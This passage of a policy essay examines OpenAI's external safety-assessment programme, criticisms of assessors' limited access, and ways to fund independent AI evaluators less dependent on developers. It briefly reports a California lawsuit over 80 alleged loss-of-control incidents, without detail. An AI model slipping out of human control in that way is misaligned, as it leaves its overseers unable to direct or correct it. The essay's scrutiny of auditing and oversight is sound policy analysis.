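All of this falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its own access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (NPR/Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.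 It has already agreed with Transluce to plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

Transluce and Apollo can publish unfavourable findings and complain about restrictions, so Mother Jones goes a little too far in concluding that the assessments don't look independent at all. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, as the article discloses.) The scope is a bigger weakness because, as Zvi points out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is what a company has most reason to keep outsiders from examining.

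OpenAI also has new reasons to care what the reports contain, because California is suing the company and the state's lawyers will read anything the assessors publish. California filed the suit in the week OpenAI announced the programme, over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Other ways to pay

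Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and devote an appendix to the alternatives. The main alternatives differ in who pays and who picks the evaluator.

| Scheme | Who provides the money | Who picks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors choose whom to fund, but the developer still decides whom to admit |
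| Voluntary industry fund | Developers, jointly | The fund |
| Compulsory levy | Developers, by law | Whoever the law names |
| Regulator-run pool | Taxpayers or fees from developers | The regulator |
| Insurance | Insurers, through premiums | The insurer |

Philanthropy now pays for most of the independent work and lets METR turn down developers' money. But if the largest donors care most about loss of control, evaluators will study that and may neglect fraud or harm to children, even if each study is good. A donor with shares in a developer would bring back the conflict of interest that the donation was meant to remove. Donors also change their minds, and Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropic support too unpredictable to sustain the field.

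They propose a voluntary fund instead. Each leading company would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million. Five companies would provide $50 million to $250 million, enough to pay for 26 to 131 biology trials at $1.9 million each.

An independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund and select and pay the assessors. Assessors would have to rotate after a set period with one company, and would have a protected channel for reporting interference. Koivula and Tlaie take inspiration from the German inspection bodies known as TÜV, which grew out of an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded after a fatal boiler explosion in 1865.

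The fund's weakness is that its contributors can leave. A company that expected a damaging report could threaten to stop paying, and the fund's managers would know how much they stood to lose. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to provide the initial money and bring the founding members together, which would give an industry body considerable influence over the rules. A formula based on total computing costs would also be harder to avoid than one based on capital spending, because a developer that rents its computing has little capital spending of its own.

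A compulsory levy would keep developers from threatening to leave. They would then argue with legislators over the rate and who has to pay, and they can afford better lobbyists than evaluators can. Income from the levy would also fall if the industry shrank, even though a company short of money may be more tempted to skimp on safety.

A pool run by a regulator comes closest to the Gujarat system. It can combine central payment with a legal right of access, which no private fund can offer. Its main weakness is the risk of political interference. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he will let them continue. A government with that attitude could let the pool run out of money. A government could also assign the harshest evaluator to a company it disliked, or the most lenient to one it saw as a national champion. Funding fixed for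 several years and a published rule for assigning evaluators would make such interference harder, though not impossible.

Insurance has the limits described earlier, and Koivula and Tlaie think it would need strong liability laws to give companies enough reason to test. An insurer might also keep an unfavourable report to itself, because understanding the risk better than its rivals gives it an advantage.

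Random assignment could be added to most of these schemes. It prevents developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator and weakens the link between a harsh report and the next contract. With so few evaluators, however, it can make almost no difference. Suppose six organisations can test a model's cyber abilities, but two have recently worked for its developer, one has staff applying for jobs there and another is fully booked. The developer would have an even chance of guessing which of the remaining two it would get, and both would know that they were likely to work for it again.
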